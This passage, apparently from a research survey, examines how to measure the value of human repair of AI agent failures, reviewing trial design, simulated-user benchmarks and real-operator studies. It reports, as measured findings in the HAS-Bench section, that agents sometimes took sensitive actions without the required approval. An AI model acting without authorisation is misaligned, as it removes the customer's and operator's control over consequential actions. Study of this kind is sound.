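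No operator should see the same task twice, because an employee who has repaired M05KNL already knows the answer when they later get it without the agent. Each task should go to two operators, one who supervises the agent and one who does the task alone. After some practice on other bookings, every operator does 20 tasks with the agent and 20 without it, in random order. This covers all 240 tasks in both conditions and lets the airline compare each operator's results between the two.

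Tasks should be assigned at random before the agent attempts any of them. If the airline sent its operators only the failures, it would reveal that the agent had failed, count lucky second attempts as rescues, and miss any damage to good runs. Atla's test could not measure such damage because it used tasks that the agent reliably fails. The damage can be large. Across 18 experiments in the VERSE study, automated edits to the harness fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134.

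Every task should count toward the system it was randomly assigned to, even if the operator never stepped in, ran out of time or gave up. Huang and Lim apply this rule to automated repairs by keeping every attempt they launch in the total. Dropping the abandoned attempts would remove the hardest tasks from whichever side abandoned more.

Whoever grades the results should see the final booking and the messages to the customer, but not which system produced them. An automated checker isn't influenced by who did the work, but it can be wrong, as it was in Anthropic's flight-booking test. A human grader who settles such cases might be too generous if they know a colleague did the work.

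Operators differ in skill, and more tasks won't fix a shortage of operators. Let *m* be the number of operators and *n* the number of tasks each one supervises. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the average benefit from one operator to another, and *σ* the standard deviation of the benefit from task to task. The standard error of the overall benefit is then

√(*τ*²/*m* + *σ*²/(*mn*))

If *τ* is 10 percentage points and *σ* is 50, twelve operators with 20 tasks each give a standard error of 4.3 points. Three operators with 80 tasks each give 6.6 points, although the total number of tasks is the same. Even with unlimited tasks, the standard error for three operators would not fall below 5.8 points. A study that treats its 240 tasks as independent tests of "human help" will therefore look more precise than it is.

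The airline should choose its main measure, hourly wage and budgets before the trial, as CausalVerify did with its hypothesis. It should also keep the trial tasks away from anyone who is still improving one of the systems. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* based some of its checks on an agent's failures, so it could not use those failures as a test. It applied the same checks, unchanged, to a different model, and they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on the 10 successes. The test was still only partly separate from development, because both models did the same 120 tasks.

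For the final comparison, the airline should plot each system's success rate against its total cost at several budgets. One system may be better when money is short and another when failures are expensive. A single score would not show the budget at which one system overtakes the other.

### Does matching remove what people contribute?

Zou and colleagues argue that researchers should judge progress by how well AI works with people, rather than by how independent it becomes. Someone who agrees could object that an agent that starts with a fact sheet of the customer's answers isn't really working alone, because the sheet already contains much of the human contribution.

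The objection is strongest when nobody could have written the fact down in advance, as with the toothpaste brand in the CowPilot study. A customer may also approve a particular itinerary after seeing it but refuse to give blanket permission beforehand. In these cases, no agent could ever have a complete fact sheet, so the matched agent is an unrealistic comparison.

Huang and colleagues argue for matching because, if a requirement is easy to state at the start, an evaluation that saves it for the feedback can't distinguish better instructions from successful correction. The difference affects what the airline buys. If operators help only by telling the agent which cabin to book, a question on the booking form could do the same for almost nothing.

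The disagreement is partly about which facts an automated system could get in real use, and at what price. A form would cover the cabin but not the toothpaste preference. Pricing human time should be less controversial, since Zou and colleagues also want researchers to measure it. They warn that studies rarely evaluate the people, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent or the person is limiting the team's performance.

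Researchers can test the agent without the facts, with the facts, and with an operator who has the same facts. Suppose the success rates are 40%, 70% and 80%. The facts then add 30 percentage points, and the operator's judgement, timing and extra attempts add another 10. If an automated debugger with the same facts and budget also reaches 80%, the airline needs a way to get facts from customers more than it needs expert repairers.

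What to match depends on the question. An airline choosing a system to use next month should let each one use whatever it would have in practice, including a customer who can answer questions, and count the cost of everything it uses. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is better at rebooking flights should give both models the same facts, permissions and budget. To find out whether people have judgement that software lacks, researchers have to match the facts, permissions, budget and verdict, and compare the operator with the best available model in the same role. An operator who does worse than the model could still be worth employing, because customers will tell a person things they would not put on a form.

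## What do experiments with simulated people show?

Tests with real operators are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the operator. A simulated user can work through hundreds of tasks overnight, following the same instructions with every agent. In these experiments, the simulated user's help often raises an agent's success rate, but how much depends heavily on what information it has and how it behaves.

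### HAS-Bench: five agents with a simulated partner

Wu and colleagues started with 2,749 tasks from two older benchmarks, kept 301, and adapted them so that a person would have something to contribute. The person might know a fact that the agent can't look up, have an unstated requirement, need to approve a risky action, or change the goal halfway through. The resulting 397 tasks cover coding (115), telecom support (100), retail (94), airline bookings (31), research proposals (30) and bargaining (27).

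Five models attempted each task once alone and once with a simulated user as an equal partner, who mostly waited for the agent to ask. GPT-4.1 played the user and graded any results that code could not check. Working with the simulated user raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across the models and domains.

GPT-4.1 gained the most in the research domain, where its success rate rose from 13.3% (4 tasks) to 66.7% (20 tasks). This gain was not typical, as success rose in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and domain, stayed the same in nine and fell in four.

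The percentages in the paper also reveal how many tasks each model gained and lost:

| Agent | Solved alone | Rescued with a partner | Lost with a partner | Solved with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 73 | 22 | 141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 69 | 19 | 119 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56 | 80 | 26 | 110 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73 | 55 | 38 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

HAS-Bench's rescue rate doesn't count the tasks an agent solved alone but failed with a simulated person. On research tasks, DeepSeek-V3 rescued 6 of its 24 failures, a rescue rate of 25%, but it also lost all 6 tasks it had solved alone, so its success rate didn't change. In the airline example from the section on scoring, GPT-4.1 rescued two tasks but lost four.

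That airline result doesn't prove that the customer got in the way. Only six tasks changed, and a split at least as uneven as four to two would happen by chance about two times in three. Each model ran once per task in each arrangement, at the least random setting, and Luan and colleagues found that many successes fail on a rerun even at that setting. Chance therefore contributes to both the rescues and the losses in the table, but it can't explain GPT-4.1's research result, where the model rescued 17 tasks and lost one.

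But in that result, GPT-4.1 was the agent, the partner and the main judge. Claude Sonnet 4 passed none of the research tasks, alone or with a partner, although it delivered a proposal in 26 of the 30 partnered runs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Claude finishing too early, since it used less human input on these tasks than any other model did in any domain. The judge may also have graded proposals from a model like itself more generously. People checked a sample of 79 scenarios and approved 91.1% of them, but they were checking the tasks, not the judge's grading or whether the simulated user behaved like a person.

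More input from the simulated user did not reliably help. An agent has to be able to do the work before it can benefit from advice. When Llama worked on coding, the simulated user took 41.4% of the steps, but Llama solved only two of 115 tasks, the same number as it solved alone.

All five agents were well behind the best models available when the paper appeared in July 2026. The newest was more than a year old, while *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark from the same month, tested GPT-5.5. *J-tau* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 passes about 89% of airline tasks and 98% of telecom tasks on Japanese versions of similar service tasks. In HAS-Bench, GPT-4.1 passed 9% of telecom tasks even with a partner. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a current agent would probably fail fewer tasks that a partner could then rescue. It might also make better use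 of help, so the average gain could be larger or smaller today.

### What kind of help worked

In 35 of the tasks, the agent needed a person's approval before taking a sensitive action. Partnership raised the share of these tasks without an unauthorized action by an average of 26.9 percentage points. Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 one channel at a time. The agent never took an unauthorized action when the user could only approve or block actions. It avoided unauthorized actions in 51% of the tasks when the user could only answer questions.

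For the other kinds of task, the researchers measured what share of the agent's failures each channel rescued. Answering questions worked best when the user had an unstated requirement, rescuing 29% of failures, compared with 17% for comments on the agent's work. When several people's wishes had to fit together, comments rescued 35% and answering questions rescued 18%. This makes sense, because people often discover that their wishes conflict only when they see a draft.

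In most cases, a single channel did better than all three together. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra channels can add redundant or badly timed exchanges. Some of these differences are only one or two tasks, so the result justifies testing simpler arrangements but not removing channels.

### When the user speaks up without being asked

In another version, the simulated user took more initiative, giving GPT-4.1 a prepared piece of relevant information at a fixed point in each coding and research task instead of waiting for a question. GPT-4.1 then succeeded on 27 tasks it had failed under equal partnership, but failed 13 on which it had succeeded.

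| Domain | Rescued | Broken | Success with equal partnership | Success with unprompted help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 19 | 6 | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research | 8 | 7 | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The coding gain is unlikely to be luck. The research gain is one task out of 30, and fifteen changed result to produce it.

A language model classified the 13 broken tasks by cause. It attributed seven to help that came too early, six of them in research, and the other six to redundant or distracting input, five of them in coding. It found no case in which the information was misleading or the agent misused it.

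It also found no failure unrelated to the help, which is hard to believe. When an agent has one run in each arrangement, some tasks will succeed in one and fail in the other by chance. A judge that has to explain why help broke a task will usually find something in the conversation to blame. Wu and colleagues could have separated chance from the effect of the help by replaying the 13 tasks several times with and without the unprompted message. Until someone does this, "too early" is a plausible but untested explanation for some of the failures.

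The simulated user also spoke at the same point whether or not the agent needed help. A real operator would look at the agent's progress before speaking.

### The choice of simulated person matters

In another test, Wu and colleagues kept the agent, tasks and private information the same and changed only the user's personality. The three coding users were a novice who gives short answers, a senior reviewer who gives detailed ones, and a very impatient programmer. GPT-4.1's success rate differed by 21.8 points between the best and worst users, more than the 13 points it gained on coding from having a partner at all. The differences were 33.4 points on research and 63 on bargaining, but less than 7 in each of the three service domains.

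The size of the benefit also depends on which model simulates the user. On a sample of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 15.0% alone, 26.7% when GPT-4.1 also simulated the user, 30.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, 33.3% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40.0% with DeepSeek-V3. Help from each simulated user raised the score, by 11.7 to 25 points, so the benefit is not limited to one simulator. But all four simulators could be unrealistic in the same ways.

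### Magentic-UI and the user with a plan

Mozannar and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in 2025 with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype that lets people edit an agent's plan. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. One question is to compute the final check digit that the database number of a taxonomic order of plants would have if it were an ISBN, the code on the back of a book. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

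The researchers tried two simulated users, neither of which had tools. The first was o4-mini, a stronger model than the one the agents used. The second was GPT-4o, the same model as the agents, but it also had a human-written plan for solving each question. Either user could comment on the agents' plan at the start and answer requests for help during the run. If the agents finished without an answer, the user supplied one.

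| Arrangement | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | None |
| With o4-mini as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With GPT-4o and the written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues present this as evidence that light human help can greatly improve an agent. In tasks where the agents asked the simulated user with the plan for help, they asked only 1.1 times on average. But that user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29, and the whole gain over the agents alone was about 35 tasks. If most of those 29 answers were right, much of the gain came from the user supplying answers the agents had not given, rather than from repairing the agents' work.

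The written plans often contained the answer. The researchers adjusted the simulated user's instructions to stop it from revealing the answer, but it still did so in about 6% of the tasks that the agents finished themselves. Even without the answer, a plan for the check-digit question would tell the agents which database to search and which formula to apply. A fair test of the user's contribution would also give the plan to the agents working alone, as in the matched baseline described in the previous section.

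With o4-mini as the simulated user, the agents asked for help in about seven tasks, yet they answered about 20 more questions correctly than they did alone. Most of the gain must have come from o4-mini's comments on the initial plan, the answers it supplied when the agents had none, or chance. A company could also use the stronger model as the agent. When o4-mini ran all of Magentic-UI without a user, it scored 42.5% on GAIA's test set, about the same as the GPT-4o agents with o4-mini as their user. This is only a rough comparison because the questions were different.

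Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time and offer any kind of help. That would be reasonable if real people, like the simulated ones, knew how to solve each task. But someone using an agent to answer a question usually doesn't have a written solution, and participants in the same group's studies with real people often accepted wrong answers. The benefit with an ordinary user could therefore be much smaller than in the simulations.

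### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Whether these results apply to people depends partly on whether simulated users act like real ones. The largest direct comparison is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

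The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score, up to 77.8%. The customers also talked differently, as a comparison between people and GPT-4o shows:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

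A person might ask for help with a return and give only the name Sarah, while a simulator typically gives a full name, e-mail address, order number and date. When something goes wrong, a person may complain that it's ridiculous, while a simulator is more likely to offer more information. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents. The percentages are approximate because the software counted these behaviours by searching for particular words and patterns.

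Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with real people. They sorted retail tasks into six levels of difficulty by running each one five times with a simulated customer, and picked three tasks from each level. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did the tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants on tasks it had never solved with the simulator. It succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people on tasks it had solved 60% of the time with the simulator.

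The first difference is partly regression to the mean. The researchers chose the hardest tasks because all five simulated runs had failed, and some new simulated runs would probably have succeeded too. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent solved about 68% of all retail tasks with the simulator, so new simulated runs would more likely have scored above 60% than below it. But with three tasks per level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

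The failures also had different causes. In 45 failed conversations with simulated customers, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 48.9% and the customer alone for 40.0%. In 45 failures with real people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. The real people misunderstood instructions, followed them only partly or left things out. An airline that used simulated customers to decide what to fix might spend too much time on the agent's tool calls and too little on helping customers explain what they want.

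Simulators represent some people worse than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's predictions were also less accurate for the second group.

All these participants were playing a role, so the studies don't show how customers behave with their own money and travel plans. The checker may also have been wrong about some outcomes. When Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task, they said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that the checker had marked as failed. Customers can't see the airline's database, so some participants may have believed an agent that was mistaken. But τ-bench accepts only one final database state, and a customer may be happy with another.

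### A simulator can follow its script and still be unrealistic

Researchers often check a simulator by looking for mistakes in its conversations. In τ²-Bench, the source of HAS-Bench's service tasks, Barres and colleagues found simulated-user errors in 47% of airline, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom conversations. The errors were serious enough to prevent success in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. If HAS-Bench's simulator had the same rate of serious errors, about four of the 31 airline tasks would be impossible to complete.

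Newer benchmarks report far fewer simulator errors. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two annotators with customer-service expertise found serious errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. *AppWorld-UL* reports that only 4 of 312 simulated replies were incorrect. These checks show that a simulator usually gives the right information and sticks to its goal, but it can do both and still be more patient and better organized than real customers.

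The agent's success rate won't show whether the simulated user is flawed either. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept a GPT-5.5 agent fixed and changed only the simulated user, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The most common fault was giving information too early. Conversations with this fault had a pass rate about 4 percentage points lower on average than those without it, but in the typical comparison the rate was 3 points higher. When the user strayed from its goal, which was less common, the pass rate was 52 points lower. *ARGUS* (2026) likewise found that many conversations with a flawed simulated user still passed the checker.

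Zhou and colleagues' "easy mode" explanation suggests that simulators make tasks easier partly by volunteering everything at once, but in UserProxyBench this habit barely changed the pass rate. The agent there was stronger and may not have needed the extra help. The comparison also wasn't randomized, and simulators may reveal more in harder conversations, which could hide a benefit. Simulated customers seem to raise scores, but it is unclear which of their habits is responsible.

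### Patience and pushback

Real customers can also give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's sales agent and its customers, 793 of whom paid. A language model wrote the customer's next message at several points in a sample of these conversations, and another model classified both the real message and the simulated one.

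The simulated versions of customers who eventually paid were quite accurate, but the simulated non-buyers were too interested. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. Simulated non-buyers often asked about the price where real ones said they were busy and stopped replying.

Booking M05KNL is different because the customer wants the agent to succeed, but a real customer might still leave before answering a third question about airports. In HAS-Bench, the simulated customer stayed to the end of even the longest version of that task. An agent therefore loses little in such a test by asking too many questions.

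Simulated users may also be better than real users at noticing when an agent is wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or agreed with a user's belief, and had a recent model, GPT-6 Luna, write the user's next message. When the assistant's challenge was wrong, Luna objected 48.8% of the time, while real users objected 23.8% of the time. When the challenge was right, the rates were similar, at 21.1% for Luna and 19.3% for real users.

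Luna sometimes corrected the person it was simulating. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, writing as that user, explained why it was wrong.

Language models decided which statements were correct and which messages were objections, so the exact rates are uncertain. When Huang used a different model to judge correctness, real users also objected more to wrong challenges than to right ones, but still about half as often as Luna did. This difference may matter more than politeness for experiments on repair, because a simulated user who recognises errors will correct an agent that a real customer would have believed.

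### Can better instructions make simulators realistic?

Researchers have tried to make simulated users behave more like people, with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found between the two. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. When Chen told a simulator that it could be bored or impatient, it expressed less interest overall, but simulated buyers became too reluctant and non-buyers remained too keen. Huang showed Luna examples of real replies, which brought its overall rate of objections closer to that of real users. However, Luna still objected about equally often whether the assistant had challenged the user or agreed, while real users objected more than twice as often after a challenge.

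Another approach is to train a model on real users' messages. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) says some of these models lower assistants' scores, and treats this as a sign that ordinary simulators hide assistants' weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested one such model, UserLM-8B, and explain the low scores differently. The model had trouble following its role and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, so a low score can result from a simulator playing the customer badly as well as from one playing it realistically.

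A simulator that resembles people may not predict the agent's success rate well. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents succeeded 61% of the time with real users. Simulators without a detailed personality were less like people on several measures, but for one of the three models tested, they produced the success rate closest to 61%.

### Why the bias matters more for measuring human help

If an airline tests two agents with the same simulated customer, an unrealistically helpful customer will probably raise both scores. The ranking may still be correct even if the scores are too high. But a comparison between an agent alone and the same agent with help uses the simulator only in the assisted runs, so an unusually helpful simulator increases the apparent value of human help.

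Simulated people may introduce an error that is large compared with the effects being measured. In the τ-bench comparison, the agent scored 14 points higher with the most favourable simulator than with people. In HAS-Bench, having a partner raised scores by an average of 8.4 points. Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong because the agents and tasks differ, and HAS-Bench's user mostly answered questions instead of bringing its own request. But the benefit with real people could be much smaller than 8.4 points.

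It could also be larger, because the HAS-Bench and Magentic-UI users mostly waited for the agent to ask, while a good operator can see a mistake on screen and step in. The studies that compare simulators with people are also about customers, not employees who supervise agents. An experienced airline employee might notice a bad booking that a customer or a simulator would miss.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people do a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from each domain. To measure repair, the airline should run those tasks with the agent alone, with a simulated helper and with a real one. If the simulated helper raises success by 20 points and the real one by 8, the airline should use the 8-point gain when deciding how many operators to hire. It could still use the simulator to choose between two versions of the agent,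 as long as tests with real helpers lead to the same choice.

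## What do experiments with real people show?

Experiments with real people usually show that human help rescues some failed tasks. How much the person contributed is less clear, because most experiments leave out a second try by the agent alone, a test of the person working alone, or both.

### Six failures at a search engine

*Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps run the shopping search engine of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. When something goes wrong, the agent has to find the cause. It first writes a skill, a set of instructions on which measurements and past cases to retrieve and how to interpret them.

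The researchers tested the agent on 104 real events for which senior engineers had already written the correct diagnosis. The agent had up to five attempts at each event. Senior engineers then wrote plain-language corrections for the six events it had failed every time.

| Stage | Events diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| First automated attempt | 82 (78.8%) |
| Up to five automated attempts | 98 (94.2%) |
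| One round of human correction | 101 (97.1%) |
| Two rounds | 102 (98.1%) |
| Three rounds | 103 (99.0%) |

The improvement from 94.2% to 97.1% came from solving three more events. Two more rounds of correction fixed one event each, and the last event was still unsolved after five rounds.

The researchers did not give the agent a sixth attempt without a correction. Its fifth attempt had solved one of the seven events still open. If a sixth attempt had the same one-in-seven chance on each of the remaining six, it would solve three or more about 4% of the time. The engineers' corrections therefore probably helped more than another attempt would have. But the engineers knew the agent's diagnoses of these six events were wrong, and they knew the search engine well, so a correction could contain much of the answer.

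A second experiment is better evidence that corrections help with later events. Liu and colleagues ran two versions of the agent on live alerts for 13 days, one that learned from feedback and a frozen one that could not update its skills or knowledge. Both started at about 75 to 80% accuracy. The version that learned stayed above 80%, while the frozen version fell to about 32% as new kinds of alert appeared. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the engineers' corrections from that of the agent's automatic learning from past cases, because the frozen version had neither.

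### Expert feedback on freelance jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) tested human feedback to AI agents on 322 real jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The jobs included translation, data entry and engineering. Experienced freelancers turned each job description into 5 to 20 criteria and judged the agent's work against them. If the work failed, the agent received the verdict and comments on each criterion, then tried again.

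| Agent's model | Jobs completed on first attempt | Jobs completed after feedback | Retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The agents never retried a failed job without feedback. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the value of the feedback from the value of a second attempt. The freelancers also used the same criteria for the feedback and the final verdict, so the agent received feedback on exactly the points it had to fix. A real client may reject work for reasons that aren't on any checklist.

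Choosing a better model helped more than adding feedback from an expert. Claude Sonnet 4 completed more jobs alone than either of the other two agents completed with feedback.

All the researchers work for Upwork, which earns money when clients hire freelancers. In a press release, Upwork (2025) said that working with people had increased completion rates by "up to 70%". This is the relative increase for GPT-5, whose completion rate rose by 14 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the larger one makes human help look more effective. Upwork also said that it had picked simple jobs, which make up less than 6% of the value of work on its platform.

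The feedback took a lot of time for such simple jobs. Reviewers typically spent about 20 minutes on each round, according to eWeek's *Upwork Says AI Works Best With Humans*. At GPT-5's rescue rate of 19%, that comes to about 105 minutes of expert time for each rescued job. An expert could probably do some of these jobs from scratch in less time.

### Reproducing published research

An experiment on scientific code had the opposite gap, because it tested people alone but never the agent alone. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers. Each person attempted ten papers, five with a coding agent running GPT-5.4 and five without AI tools. The researchers assigned the papers at random and limited each session to three hours.

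Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 2.8, calculated from the reported standard error). The real difference may be larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent ran out of time and none of those with it did. People matched the published result in 18 of 25 sessions with the agent and 15 of 25 without it.

In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after the person had started it. Participants recorded 30 obstacles, and 10 of them needed a person. These 10 came from only five sessions, and the help varied a lot:

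- The agent ran the code on the wrong sample of the data, and the person told it to check the paper.
- The agent estimated that training 40 models would take more than ten days, and the person agreed to use models that the paper's authors had already trained.
- The agent hit a difficult software error and suggested switching to an older version of the programming language R. The person only had to approve.

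In the last case, the instructions that came with the paper's code already specified the older version. The agent might have tried that version without asking, but its prompt required it to stop and consult the person after two or three failed attempts to solve a problem. The count of 10 obstacles therefore reflects how often the agent received help under this rule, and nobody knows how many it would have overcome alone.

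The study also measured how long each session lasted, not how long the person worked, so it can't show how much labour the agent saved.

### Software engineers at Atlassian

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024) describes a much larger trial in ordinary work, without a comparison group. Atlassian, a software company, gave its engineers an agent called HULA. The agent wrote a plan for a coding task, the engineer reviewed it, and the agent then wrote the code. The engineer could submit the code for colleagues to review and merge into the company's software.

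Engineers used HULA on 663 tasks over two months. The agent produced a plan for 527, and engineers approved 433 of them. It then wrote code for 376 tasks. Engineers submitted the code for 95 of these, and colleagues merged 56, or 8% of the original 663.

The 8% doesn't show whether human feedback helped. In an earlier test without feedback, HULA's code closely resembled the engineers' own code for 30% of 369 finished Atlassian tasks. But those were different tasks, and a language model judged the resemblance, so the two percentages aren't comparable. An engineer who abandoned a task may have found the code useless, or may have used part of it and finished the task by hand.

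In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA to generate code, 61% agreed that the code was easy to understand and modify, while 33% agreed that it solved their task. The agent may therefore have given them a useful starting point more often than the merged code suggests. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 merged contributions, which shows that engineers kept using the agent. However, we can't tell how often the agent succeeded without knowing the number of attempts.

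Even with a proper comparison group, Atlassian would still have trouble judging the code. In a follow-up paper, *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents*, Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that running software tests was expensive and that grades from language models varied.

### Taking control of a browser or a robot

When people can take over from an agent, the result depends partly on their own ability to do the task. Huq and colleagues tested the CowPilot browser extension on five common websites. Together, the person and the agent completed 95% of the tasks, with the person performing 15.2% of the steps. Even that small share can matter, because a single click can decide whether a web task succeeds. A person who can use the mouse can also finish many such tasks alone, so the 95% measures the team's performance, not how well the agent responds to correction.

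Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested the person and the machine separately as well as together in *Reducing Mental Workload through On-Demand Human Assistance for Physical Action Failures*. They asked twelve people, mostly students, to clear six pieces of rubbish from a mock home using two robots, one with an arm and one with a box on wheels. Participants had 25 minutes for each of three arrangements. In one, called REPAIR, a language model directed the robots. When an action failed, it called the person, who could then control the robots remotely.

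| Arrangement | Average number of items cleared (of 6) | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person controls both robots throughout | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Language model asks the person for help | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Language model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without help, the language model cleared nothing in any of the twelve trials. It often repeated the same failed action, such as looking for an object that the robot had dropped. A simple rule of moving to the next object after three failures might have done better, so the unaided model is a very weak baseline.

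People cleared more items when they controlled the robots throughout than when they waited for a request, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. With REPAIR, some participants typed instructions instead of taking control, and the robot didn't interpret the instructions correctly.

Participants' overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, although the paper's title refers to reducing mental workload. The procedure lists the arrangements in one order, with full remote control first. If all participants followed that order, they had already practised controlling the robots before they tried REPAIR, and they may have been more tired.

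### Does the team beat its better member?

A fair comparison also needs the result for the person alone, as the earlier cost example showed. The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Agent alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bian Que | 94.2% after five attempts | Not tested | 97.1% after one correction |
| UpBench, GPT-5 | 19.6% | Not tested | 33.5% |
| Reproducing research | Not tested | 15 of 25 sessions | 18 of 25 sessions |
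| HULA in daily use | Not tested | Not tested | 56 of 663 tasks |
| REPAIR | 0 items | 2.7 items | 1.6 items |

Of these five, only the robot experiment measured all three, and there the team did worse on average than the person alone.

That result is common in older research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

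Two of the experiments show how both findings can be true. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73%, and together they were right 69%. The AI helped the people, but they sometimes overruled it when it was right. In the other, people identified birds in photographs. They scored 81% alone and the AI scored 73%, but together they scored 90%, because people who were good at the task could also tell when to trust the AI.

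In the meta-analysis, teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. They also tended to do worse when making decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, than when creating something, such as a text.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most tested people who made a decision after receiving advice from an AI. Human repair differs because the agent does the work and the person may know something the agent can't find out, such as which cabin a customer wants. The meta-analysis applies more closely to an employee who reviews the agent's judgement using the same information the agent had. If the agent is usually right, that employee could make the results worse.

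### When people won't work without AI

Testing people alone is also becoming harder. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. *METR measuring the impact of early 2025 AI*, a forum post about the trial, explains that the developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

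The trial compared people with and without AI tools, so it didn't measure how well they repaired an agent's mistakes. But it suggests we shouldn't rely on operators' impressions of whether working with an agent saves time, since they could think it does when it slows them down.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. According to *AI coding tools and productivity*, an article about the results, ten developers from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI. Another 47 developers were 4% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

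METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Those who refused may be the ones who benefit most from AI, in which case the trial underestimates the speedup. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still concludes that recent models speed developers up. METR bases this partly on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

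A company that tests human repair, such as an airline, could have the same problem. If operators can choose which bookings to make without the agent, they will probably leave the tedious ones to the agent. The airline should therefore assign the bookings itself and record every refusal. It should also run the test before its operators forget how to make bookings without the agent.

### Does the operator's skill matter?

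The people in these studies had very different skills. Bian Que used senior engineers, UpBench used highly rated freelancers, and the robot study used mostly students. Differences between the studies' results could be due to the people as much as to the agents.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares Claude Code users, drawing on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating measured knowledge of the subject, not programming skill, so an accountant who had never written a program could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules the program had to enforce.

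Anthropic looked separately at sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Repair matters most in these sessions.

| Outcome of sessions that ran into trouble | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | About 80% |
| Failure with no code written | 19% | 5 to 7% |

The figures are adjusted for the type and value of the task, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement was between novices and users with intermediate expertise. Intermediate users already achieved at least partial success in about 80% of these sessions.

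If the pattern holds elsewhere, an airline would gain more from teaching new operators the basics of its booking rules than from replacing competent operators with experts. Programming skill also seems to matter less than one might expect. Among sessions that produced code, there was firm evidence of success in 34% of those run by people in software jobs, compared with 29% of those run by everyone else.

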